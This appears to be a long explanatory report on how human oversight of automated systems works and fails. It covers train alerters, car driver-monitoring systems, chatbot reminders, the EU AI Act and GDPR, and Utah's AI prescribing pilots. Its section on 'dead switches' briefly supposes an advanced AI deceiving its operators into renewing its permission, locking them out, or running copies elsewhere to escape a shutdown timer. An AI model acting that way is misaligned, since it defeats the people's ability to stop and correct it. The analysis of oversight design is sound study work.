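Accident reports can't show how often alerters succeed, because a train that stops safely after its driver collapses produces no collision to investigate. They do identify other safeguards that are needed, such as positive train control, which brakes a train automatically if it is about to pass a stop signal. The NTSB concluded that a working system of this kind would have prevented the Hoxie accident. It reacts to the hazard itself and works whether or not the driver is paying attention.

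### From hands on the wheel to eyes on the road

Cars with partial automation steer and control their own speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The older method of checking whether the driver is watching measures torque, the slight turning force a hand exerts on the steering wheel. It has the same weakness as the alerter's button, since a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone.

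The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) studied how this worked in Teslas running Autopilot, which combines automatic steering with cruise control. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. For 109 of these, the investigators had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for at least ten in 19 of those.

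In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's reaction, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact. Yet drivers crashed while meeting Tesla's criteria for engagement. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a "weak driver engagement system" with an Autopilot that could operate in many conditions. Autopilot's design also discouraged drivers from helping to steer. It resisted their adjustments, and its automatic steering switched off if they overcame that resistance, whereas competing systems paused and then resumed by themselves.

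These figures cover only crashes, so they don't measure how many accidents the warnings prevented. But they show that a driver could satisfy the check and still miss something that had been in plain view for ten seconds.

In December 2023, Tesla issued a recall that was carried out through a software update. The update enlarged the warnings on some models, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and made the checks stricter near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. Drivers who were repeatedly cut off for inattention would lose Autopilot for a week. The update also added a setting, which drivers could turn on or off, to prevent confusion about whether the automatic steering was still on.

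By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is almost 99%, but the figure doesn't measure whether drivers paid attention. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter sent to Tesla in May 2024, had already listed 20 crashes in cars with the update. When NHTSA's test centre obscured the cabin camera, it found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Without a figure for miles driven, the 20 crashes don't show that the update failed, but the camera test suggests that part of it depended on a sensor drivers could cover.

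Drivers still appear to fall asleep in these cars. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos that seem to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited the videos in a letter to the transportation secretary that September and asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards on drivers who block the camera or wear sunglasses or hats. Videos posted online show that this can happen, but they are a poor guide to how common it is.

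### What an eye-tracking camera can miss

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes measures something closer to attention than steering-wheel torque, but designers still have to decide what resets its timer. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked before impact.

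In San Antonio, the driver repeatedly looked away from the road, probably at the navigation system. Each glance back reset the distraction timer but was too short for him to notice the stationary car. In Philadelphia, Ford's system couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object held in the same line of sight, so it would have let the driver use her phone without a warning. She was also impaired by alcohol and driving about 27 mph over the limit, so better monitoring might not have prevented the crash.

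The NTSB recommended that Ford's system add up short distractions over a longer period. Suppose a driver looks at a screen for 2.5 seconds, then at the road for half a second, and keeps repeating this. A timer that sounds after three continuous seconds of looking away from the road would never go off, even though he spends 25 of every 30 seconds looking at the screen. A limit of ten seconds away in any 30 would trigger a warning during his fourth look at the screen, less than 12 seconds after he started.

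Current standards do some of this. UN Regulation 171, an international standard for driver-assistance systems, requires a warning once the driver has looked away for about five seconds. The 2023 protocol of Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, covers repeated short glances away from the road as well as long ones, and uses the limit in the example, a total of ten seconds of looking away within 30. NTSB considers the Euro NCAP tests, and those of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the US, more stringent than anything American regulators require, and sees an urgent need for US performance requirements. Even the best of these tests only check where a driver's eyes point, so they can miss a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

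### Three-hour reminders from companion chatbots

Some recent laws require timed reminders from companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or romantic partner. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires the operator to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and then at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires three-hour reminders only for users the operator knows to be minors, and these must also suggest taking a break. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would require human-like AI services to prompt users to pause after two hours.

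These reminders are much weaker than an alerter because the chatbot carries on if the user ignores them. The user could already close the app, so a reminder gives them some information and a convenient moment to stop, but no new power over the system. It also doesn't notify a parent or doctor that something may be wrong. It might help a teenager who has lost track of time or begun to treat the chatbot as a person, but someone who already knows it is software and prefers its company anyway learns nothing from being told again.

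The three-hour interval also misses a lot of heavy use. A fifteen-year-old in California who talks to a chatbot for two and a half hours every evening spends over 17 hours a week on it without ever triggering a reminder. Whether longer use triggers one depends on what ends a "continuing" interaction. If a ten-minute break resets the timer, a user could spend most of the day with the chatbot and see no reminder to stop, much as Ford's driver avoided a warning by glancing at the road.

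California's law will produce little evidence about whether the reminders work. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and describe their procedures for conversations about suicide. They don't have to report how many users took a break after a reminder or how soon those users came back.

The Chinese draft also requires a human to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact if the user explicitly talks of suicide or self-harm. This is a stronger measure than a timed reminder because it lets a person intervene when it matters. Unlike a timed reminder, though, it depends on the system detecting the danger.

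### Dead switches: permission that lapses

Some AI safety writers propose applying the alerter's logic to advanced AI systems, so that an AI's permission to run would lapse unless a person renewed it. They call this a dead switch, after the dead man's switch that stops a machine when its operator lets go. In a simple version, the electricity for a cluster of AI chips passes through a switch with a mechanical timer, which cuts the power if nobody resets it within, say, a week.

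A dead switch is attractive because it makes the system safe by default, provided that stopping it does no harm. An ordinary off switch works only if someone notices a problem, decides to act and manages to reach the switch. A dead switch requires none of these steps, so it would still work if an AI had locked its operators out of their accounts, or if the operators suspected a problem but couldn't agree on what it was. It is also politically realistic, because a company that expects its AI to behave can accept a switch it never expects to trigger.

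A physical timer can't stop a copy of the AI that is running on computers elsewhere, and a fast system could do a lot of damage in a week. Whoever renews permission also gains power, because they can threaten to withhold it. An AI capable of deceiving its operators might persuade them to renew, in which case the timer would protect only against an AI that had cut its operators off.

The most likely failure is that renewal becomes routine. Someone who renews permission every Monday for two years will do it 104 times, probably without ever finding a reason to refuse. By then, renewing may take no more thought than pressing the button at Port Hedland. A colleague tired of weekend outages may also automate the renewal, and the switch will then respond to a script, just as the alerter at Hoxie responded to a horn.

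To guard against this, the renewal could require something that only someone who had examined the system would know, such as which of its actions that week had the largest effect. This resembles Schulman's quiz, except that the system would stop if nobody passed. It would take work every week, and an organisation that used to renew permission casually would be tempted to ask easy questions.

The alerter formula suggests a better way to set the interval, which is to limit how much the system can do between renewals. Suppose a company lets an agent make at most five payments without a sign that someone is supervising it. An agent that makes ten payments an hour would need a renewal every 30 minutes. At 1,000 payments an hour, the interval falls to 18 seconds, which is too short for anyone to examine the payments. The company would have to slow the agent down or rely on a control that acts on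 the payments themselves, such as a spending cap at the bank, which works even if the supervisor is asleep.

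## European law: when human involvement counts

The US rule for locomotive alerters specifies, to within ten seconds, when an alarm must sound. The European Union's AI Act contains no comparable figure. It makes "effective" human oversight a condition of using high-risk AI systems and leaves companies, standards bodies and eventually judges to work out what that involves. An older EU law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts some decisions that a machine makes alone, so a company can avoid the restriction by involving a person in the decision.

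### The clauses of Article 14

High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The Act divides responsibility for them between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software firm sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The loan officer who sees each score before deciding on the application is the human overseer.

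The first paragraph of Article 14 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the second, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. A loan officer who signs only so that the bank can blame someone doesn't serve that aim. The third requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

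The fourth paragraph lists five things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability | At the bank | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows it learned from few self-employed applicants | How much understanding is enough |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows she may trust a score because a computer produced it | Whether awareness changes her decisions |
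| Interpret the output correctly | She knows what chance of default a score of 640 implies | Whether the explanation she relies on is accurate |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She approves a loan despite a bad score | Whether overriding costs her time or her bonus |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | She suspends scoring after a faulty update | What happens if nobody presses stop |

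The clause on automation bias is the weakest of the five. A provider can tell the loan officer about the bias on a training slide, but knowing about it may not help her resist it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision. A system that acts on its own while a person monitors it and can stop it might comply, if that level of oversight suits the risk. The article also doesn't specify what a system should do when a person doesn't respond.

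### Two people for a face match

The fifth paragraph is much more specific and covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd that match a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a camera system produces 100 matches, of which 80 are wrong, and an officer working alone accepts 40% of the wrong ones, making 32 mistaken identifications. If two officers judge independently and both must agree, they accept only 16% of the wrong matches (0.4 × 0.4), or about 13. They also lose some correct matches. If each officer confirms 90% of the 20 correct ones, one officer would confirm 18 and the pair about 16. But if the second officer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the pair still makes 32 mistakes, so most of the benefit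 depends on the officers checking "separately".

The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, make the check easier to satisfy. In the text that DATUREX reproduces, the two people may belong to the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatic entries in the system's log could be enough to record their checks. The log could therefore show a fully completed check even if the second person clicked without looking at the face.

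The requirement also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exemption, since police and border forces are the most obvious users of this technology, and their mistakes can lead to an arrest. Other parts of the Act still prohibit police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match, but one person's confirmation might satisfy that rule.

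### The deployer's part

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisation must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Authority and support matter because a good interface can't help an overseer whose manager punishes delays. If the provider designed the scoring system for an officer who has ten minutes per application and the bank gives her one, the bank is at fault. The provider could in principle prevent this by stating a maximum workload in the instructions. But a limit would make its product more expensive to use, so it has little commercial reason to set one. The bank might also contest the limit, because Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise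 its own resources.

The Act itself sets no maximum workload, no interval at which an overseer must check the system, and no minimum share of errors the overseer must catch. A loan officer with 480 applications in an eight-hour day has one minute for each. A regulator could argue that this isn't effective oversight, but would have to rely on general words such as "effectively" and "commensurate".

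The article is general because it has to cover exam marking, credit and medical devices, and one minute may be enough time for one task and far too little for another. But Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant. A company could choose the cheapest one and justify it afterwards as the best available. They also expect the uncertainty to deter small businesses that can't afford a compliance department.

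### Postponed until 2027 and 2028

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

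Lawmakers attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. These documents are the most likely place for figures on workload or performance.

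Many existing systems may be exempt for longer. A hiring tool that reaches the market before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Frequent redesigns will probably bring many commercial AI products under the rules, but the exemption gives providers some reason to delay a redesign, even one that would make the system easier to oversee.

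The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now support their staff in developing AI literacy, but needn't guarantee any particular level of it. Article 26 still requires people assigned to oversight to have the necessary training.

### Adding a person does not make a system low-risk

Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, a company cannot avoid the Act's duties by having a person make the final decision. A person's participation "has no effect on the classification of the system" (quoted in Data Protection Report, 2026). The classification depends mainly on what the provider intends the system to do, so a credit-scoring system keeps its classification even if a loan officer reads the score. The law firm Arthur Cox summarises the position as making oversight a prerequisite for complying with the high-risk rules.

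A system on the list of sensitive uses can be exempt from the high-risk classification if it does only limited work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for somebody else's assessment. The human's role can be evidence that the system's task is limited. For example, software that writes a job advertisement from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications may be exempt, but not if it chooses the qualifications itself. A tool that ranks the applicants is high-risk even if the recruiter reads every application, and a system that profiles individuals can never use the exemption.

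This approach is sensible because it makes the company justify what the machine does before it gets credit for having a person involved. But the guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and Secure Privacy (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It doesn't appear to have done so by early December.

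### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR has applied since 2018, so more is known about how companies and courts treat such rules. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

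The word "solely" gives the bank an incentive to add a token human step. If its software refuses loans on its own, the bank needs one of the exceptions and a procedure for appeals. If an employee presses "confirm" on each refusal, the bank can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. At five seconds per click, 1,000 refusals would take less than an hour and a half of staff time.

This model had spread widely by 2022, when Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, published *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found that 20 restrict or regulate "solely" automated decisions. Taken literally, these policies offer little protection if any human involvement is enough to avoid them. They also miss most of the controversial cases in government, because a person such as a judge or social worker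 usually makes the final decision already.

As early as 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data-protection authorities, said in guidance quoted by Green that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant information. The UK's regulator similarly advised that rubber-stamping a decision doesn't take it outside Article 22.

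### How courts answered token involvement

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this reasoning to drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts because it suspected them of fraud, and argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal judges found that the human contribution was little more than symbolic. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications the reviewers had, and the drivers had no real chance to give their side before losing their accounts.

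In the related cases, the court treated Uber's allocation of rides as automated decision-making, along with Ola's scores for the probability that a driver was committing fraud. Drivers were therefore entitled to information about how such decisions worked, subject to limits.

The rulings make it much harder for a company to evade the GDPR by having an employee click to approve the software's decision, because a company that relies on its reviewers may have to prove what they did. A conversation with the driver is useful evidence, and it can also reveal facts that the software lacks, such as an innocent reason for a strange route. An employee who sees only the fraud score and the data behind it can easily repeat the software's mistake.

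In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a different form of human involvement. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA about her score, but it gave her only general information about its method. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision about her.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as the bank, "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not be covered because it didn't make the final decision, and the bank might not be covered because a human employee did. Even if the bank were covered, it couldn't explain how the score was calculated. The court also confirmed that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so it protects people whether or not they object.

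Under this ruling, the earlier steps of a process can now fall under Article 22 even if a human makes the final decision. But courts still have to decide how much reliance counts as strong reliance. If loan officers follow a score in 98% of cases, they may be rubber-stamping it, or they may have examined every case and found that the score was usually right. The agreement rate doesn't show how they respond when the score is wrong, which is what matters.

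The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends a "presumption of automation" where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations (*TechDispatch #2/2025*, September 2025). This means the deployer should treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself and design the oversight accordingly, for example with an interface that prompts critical thinking.

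One of its examples is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to classify suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Another is the algorithm that England's exams regulator used to adjust grades in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower results than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

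The EDPS paper does not interpret the law, so a company could ignore the presumption without breaking a law. The presumption is still a better starting point than assuming that a human signature means a human made the decision, because a company that adopts it has to plan for reviewers who usually agree with the AI system.

### Can people do what the policies ask?

Green doubts that better wording can fix these policies. Besides the 20 documents on solely automated decisions, the survey covers 14 that emphasise human discretion and seven that require "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that the reviewer must be able to understand the algorithm, disagree with it and avoid depending on it. Article 14 describes similar abilities, and the survey included the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

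The sample can't show how common each approach is worldwide, because Green looked for documents through searches and news coverage, and ten of the 41 concern risk-assessment tools that were already controversial in the US. The evidence about whether people can do what the documents require matters more to the argument.

Much of that evidence is discouraging. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial. The power to override let some judges add their own bias, as they tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

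The evidence is mixed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool helps staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, one evaluation found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The research on judges is also harder to interpret than experiments with planted errors, because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have committed a crime if released. Green's conclusion that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms is well supported as a default assumption, but it doesn't show that every group of reviewers will fail.

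The Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested the assumption on the kind of decisions that the AI Act covers. In its experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), about 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. The researchers compared a generic system that discriminated with one they had programmed to be fair.

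Participants were equally likely to follow either system's advice, so their oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. They made less gender-biased choices with the fair system, although their own prejudices still affected those choices. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

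This is strong evidence against relying on case-by-case review to catch discrimination, though an experiment can't reproduce years of training or the prospect of a lawsuit. The task may be nearly impossible anyway. Suppose a hiring system prefers the man in 60% of comparisons between equally qualified men and women. Each recommendation looks reasonable because the system has to choose one of the two. A reviewer would need to see about 200 such comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this pattern from a fair system's 50%. An analyst with the company's records could find it in an afternoon, so auditing many past decisions is better suited to this harm than reviewing decisions one at a time. Changing the system also helped in the experiment, while having a person review the biased system's recommendations didn't.

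### Legitimising a bad system

Green's second criticism is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because a faulty system is easier to adopt when people are expected to correct it. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court acknowledged that a risk score called COMPAS was imperfect but allowed judges to use it in sentencing, relying on them to exercise discretion over each score. Allegheny County similarly argued that its tool would have few if any unintended adverse effects, because staff were willing to use their own judgement.

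If the correction fails, the vendor and the agency's leaders can scapegoat the employee who accepted the output, just as the bank could scapegoat a loan officer who has one minute per application.

Green proposes replacing this reliance on individuals with institutional oversight, which has two stages. First, a government agency must justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, a human reviewer can't make it acceptable. The agency must also provide evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. Second, the agency must publish its justification, and it can't use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it democratically.

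This proposal's main strength is that it puts the burden of proof on the agency before anyone is harmed. Under Article 22, a person who loses a benefit through an automated decision may have to request a human review, and many people don't know how to do that or can't wait for the outcome.

Other researchers share much of the diagnosis but want to repair human oversight. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and suggests rules borrowed from democratic institutions, such as collective decisions and limited terms of office. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. On this view, some of the failures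 Green describes happened because the reviewers lacked one or more of these, and better-equipped reviewers might not fail.

A more awkward objection is that Green's test could block an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than officials do. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and fairly than public servants. Suppose officials working alone wrongly reject 10% of valid benefit claims, and an algorithm whose reviewers approve everything wrongly rejects 7%. The agency would fail Green's test because the oversight has no effect, and if it used officials alone instead, 30 more of every 1,000 valid claimants would be wrongly refused. The agency could try to pass by dropping its claim that the reviewers add protection, but then it would have to defend a fully automated system in public. Green might fairly reply that accuracy isn't everything, since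 a claimant may deserve a decision-maker who can respond to unusual circumstances, but the official would then need the time and authority to do so.

Public approval also has weaknesses. A majority may approve a system whose errors fall on a minority. Few citizens will read a technical report about benefit claims, so an independent body would be better than a public consultation at testing the agency's evidence.

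The AI Act contains a partial version of the first stage. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private companies to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they deploy it, and to describe how humans will oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the duty starts on 2 December 2027, and deployers must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. But they don't have to show that their reviewers catch mistakes, and they can start using the system without the public's approval.

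## Utah's AI prescribing pilots: review that loosens in stages

Unlike the AI Act, Utah's trials of AI that prescribes medicine reduce human review in stages. Doctors approve every prescription at first, and a company with a good enough record can move on to lighter review.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend enforcement of some laws for a company during a trial. Doctronic, a health technology company, began renewing prescriptions under such an arrangement in January 2026. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Both sides signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in the title.

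### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances, which the law restricts because people might abuse them.

Suppose a man has run out of refills for his blood-pressure tablets. He proves his identity and uploads a photograph of the bottle. The system checks his name against the label and searches Surescripts, a national prescription database, for a more recent prescription. It asks whether the drug still works and whether he has side effects, allergies, other medicines or new health problems. If his answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the renewal to his pharmacy. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, gives the price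 as $4. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fortune (2026) that the process almost always takes less than 30 minutes.

The AI must pass the case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a different dose, if the information conflicts, if the case is complex or outside the guidelines, or if the drug may be causing complications. The man can also ask for a doctor at any point. His pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor, so a professional outside the company can still object after Doctronic's doctors stop approving each case.

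### What the agreement requires in each phase

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Under the agreement, the count is 250 patients across all the drugs, and only phase three uses sampling. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, reads the first two phases the same way, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Press accounts differ from the agreement. Fortune and Dinsmore both count the first 250 renewals separately for each category of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases.

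The list sorts the drugs into nine classes, so counting by class would have required 2,250 approvals in advance. Doctronic may be following a stricter rule than its agreement requires.

State officials say Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety, as well as reach 250 patients, before phase two. The agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. The state was more specific with Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, then more than 99% of the next 1,000.

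### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from Doctronic's first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed 28% to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%.

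A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, so the two published figures measure different things. At these rates, 1,000 requests would divide roughly as follows.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
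| AI recommended renewal and neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| AI passed the case on and the doctor thought this appropriate | 193 |
| AI passed the case on and the doctor thought this overcautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is inflated because only cases that the first doctor had questioned went to a second, so the second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. If two doctors each objected to 9% of cases at random, at least one of them would approve 99%. The 91% figure is more informative, and it would be too low to pass Legion's test.

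Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has started an independent evaluation, but no findings from it appear to be public. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This comparison is useful because careful doctors also disagree about some renewals.

But the doctors were judging information the AI had gathered. If the man forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the AI didn't ask the right question, both doctors could approve the renewal based on the same incomplete information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that Surescripts lacks reliable information on laboratory results, blood-pressure trends and new diagnoses. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full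 medical records or take a free telehealth appointment, but patients could refuse both.

The office argued in its defence that ordinary renewals aren't very thorough either. A doctor covering for a colleague often works through a queue of requests with little individual review, and most states let pharmacists give some refills when they can't reach the prescriber. That comparison is fair for a patient whose alternative is a rushed approval or no medicine. But the office conceded that missing information matters most in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's pilot covers.

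### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it started. Its members argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, and that patients who keep refilling without one may spend months or years on outdated treatment.

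State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They added that they could change or cancel the pilot if it became unsafe.

This answer was reasonable for phase one, but the board was worried about the AI renewing prescriptions by itself. Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story from July. Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare still described it as being in phase one. The American College of Physicians (2026) had urged the board in a June letter to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight.

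The board didn't get the suspension it wanted, but its members' criticism helped change the pilot. In its May memorandum, the state proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, and asking patients on certain blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each refill. The state later reported that it had removed one drug from the list, and it set up a joint working group with the board.

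Reviewing renewals one at a time might never have produced these changes. A doctor can approve every flecainide refill that looks normal without asking whether flecainide should be on the list.

The state also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In October, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) barred another company, Nolla Health, from disclaiming liability for harm caused by its AI's prescriptions.

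### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its AI can start a treatment. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes a one-year trial limited to topical acne treatments. Adult patients answer questions and scan their faces from five angles, and the app produces a plan and perhaps a prescription in 10 to 15 minutes.

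ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's account of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. The AI then issues prescriptions directly up to the 500th patient, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. In the third stage, a doctor checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect.

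To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Since the company announced the launch on 5 October, it can't reach the third stage before late December 2026.

More pilots are coming, including one from the company August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals, so the choice of thresholds could soon affect far more than acne creams and refills.

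### How much a clean record proves

At first glance, 250 patients without a serious error looks like strong evidence of safety. But suppose the AI makes a serious error with probability p in each case. The chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The last column below applies the upper limit to 20,000 prescriptions, which is plausible because Doctronic's founders told Fortune the system could serve tens of thousands of patients in its first year.

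| Cases without a serious error | True rate may still be | Errors in 20,000 prescriptions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3% | 600 |
| 250 (Doctronic, phase one) | 1.2% | 240 |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 120 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two phases) | 0.24% | 48 |

The true rate could be much lower, even zero, but the clean record can't show that. A 3% limit may be tolerable for creams if the worst likely result is irritated skin, but 1.2% could be far too high for blood thinners.

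The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they notice only half, each limit doubles, and 250 cases with no detected serious errors are compatible with a true rate as high as 2.4%.

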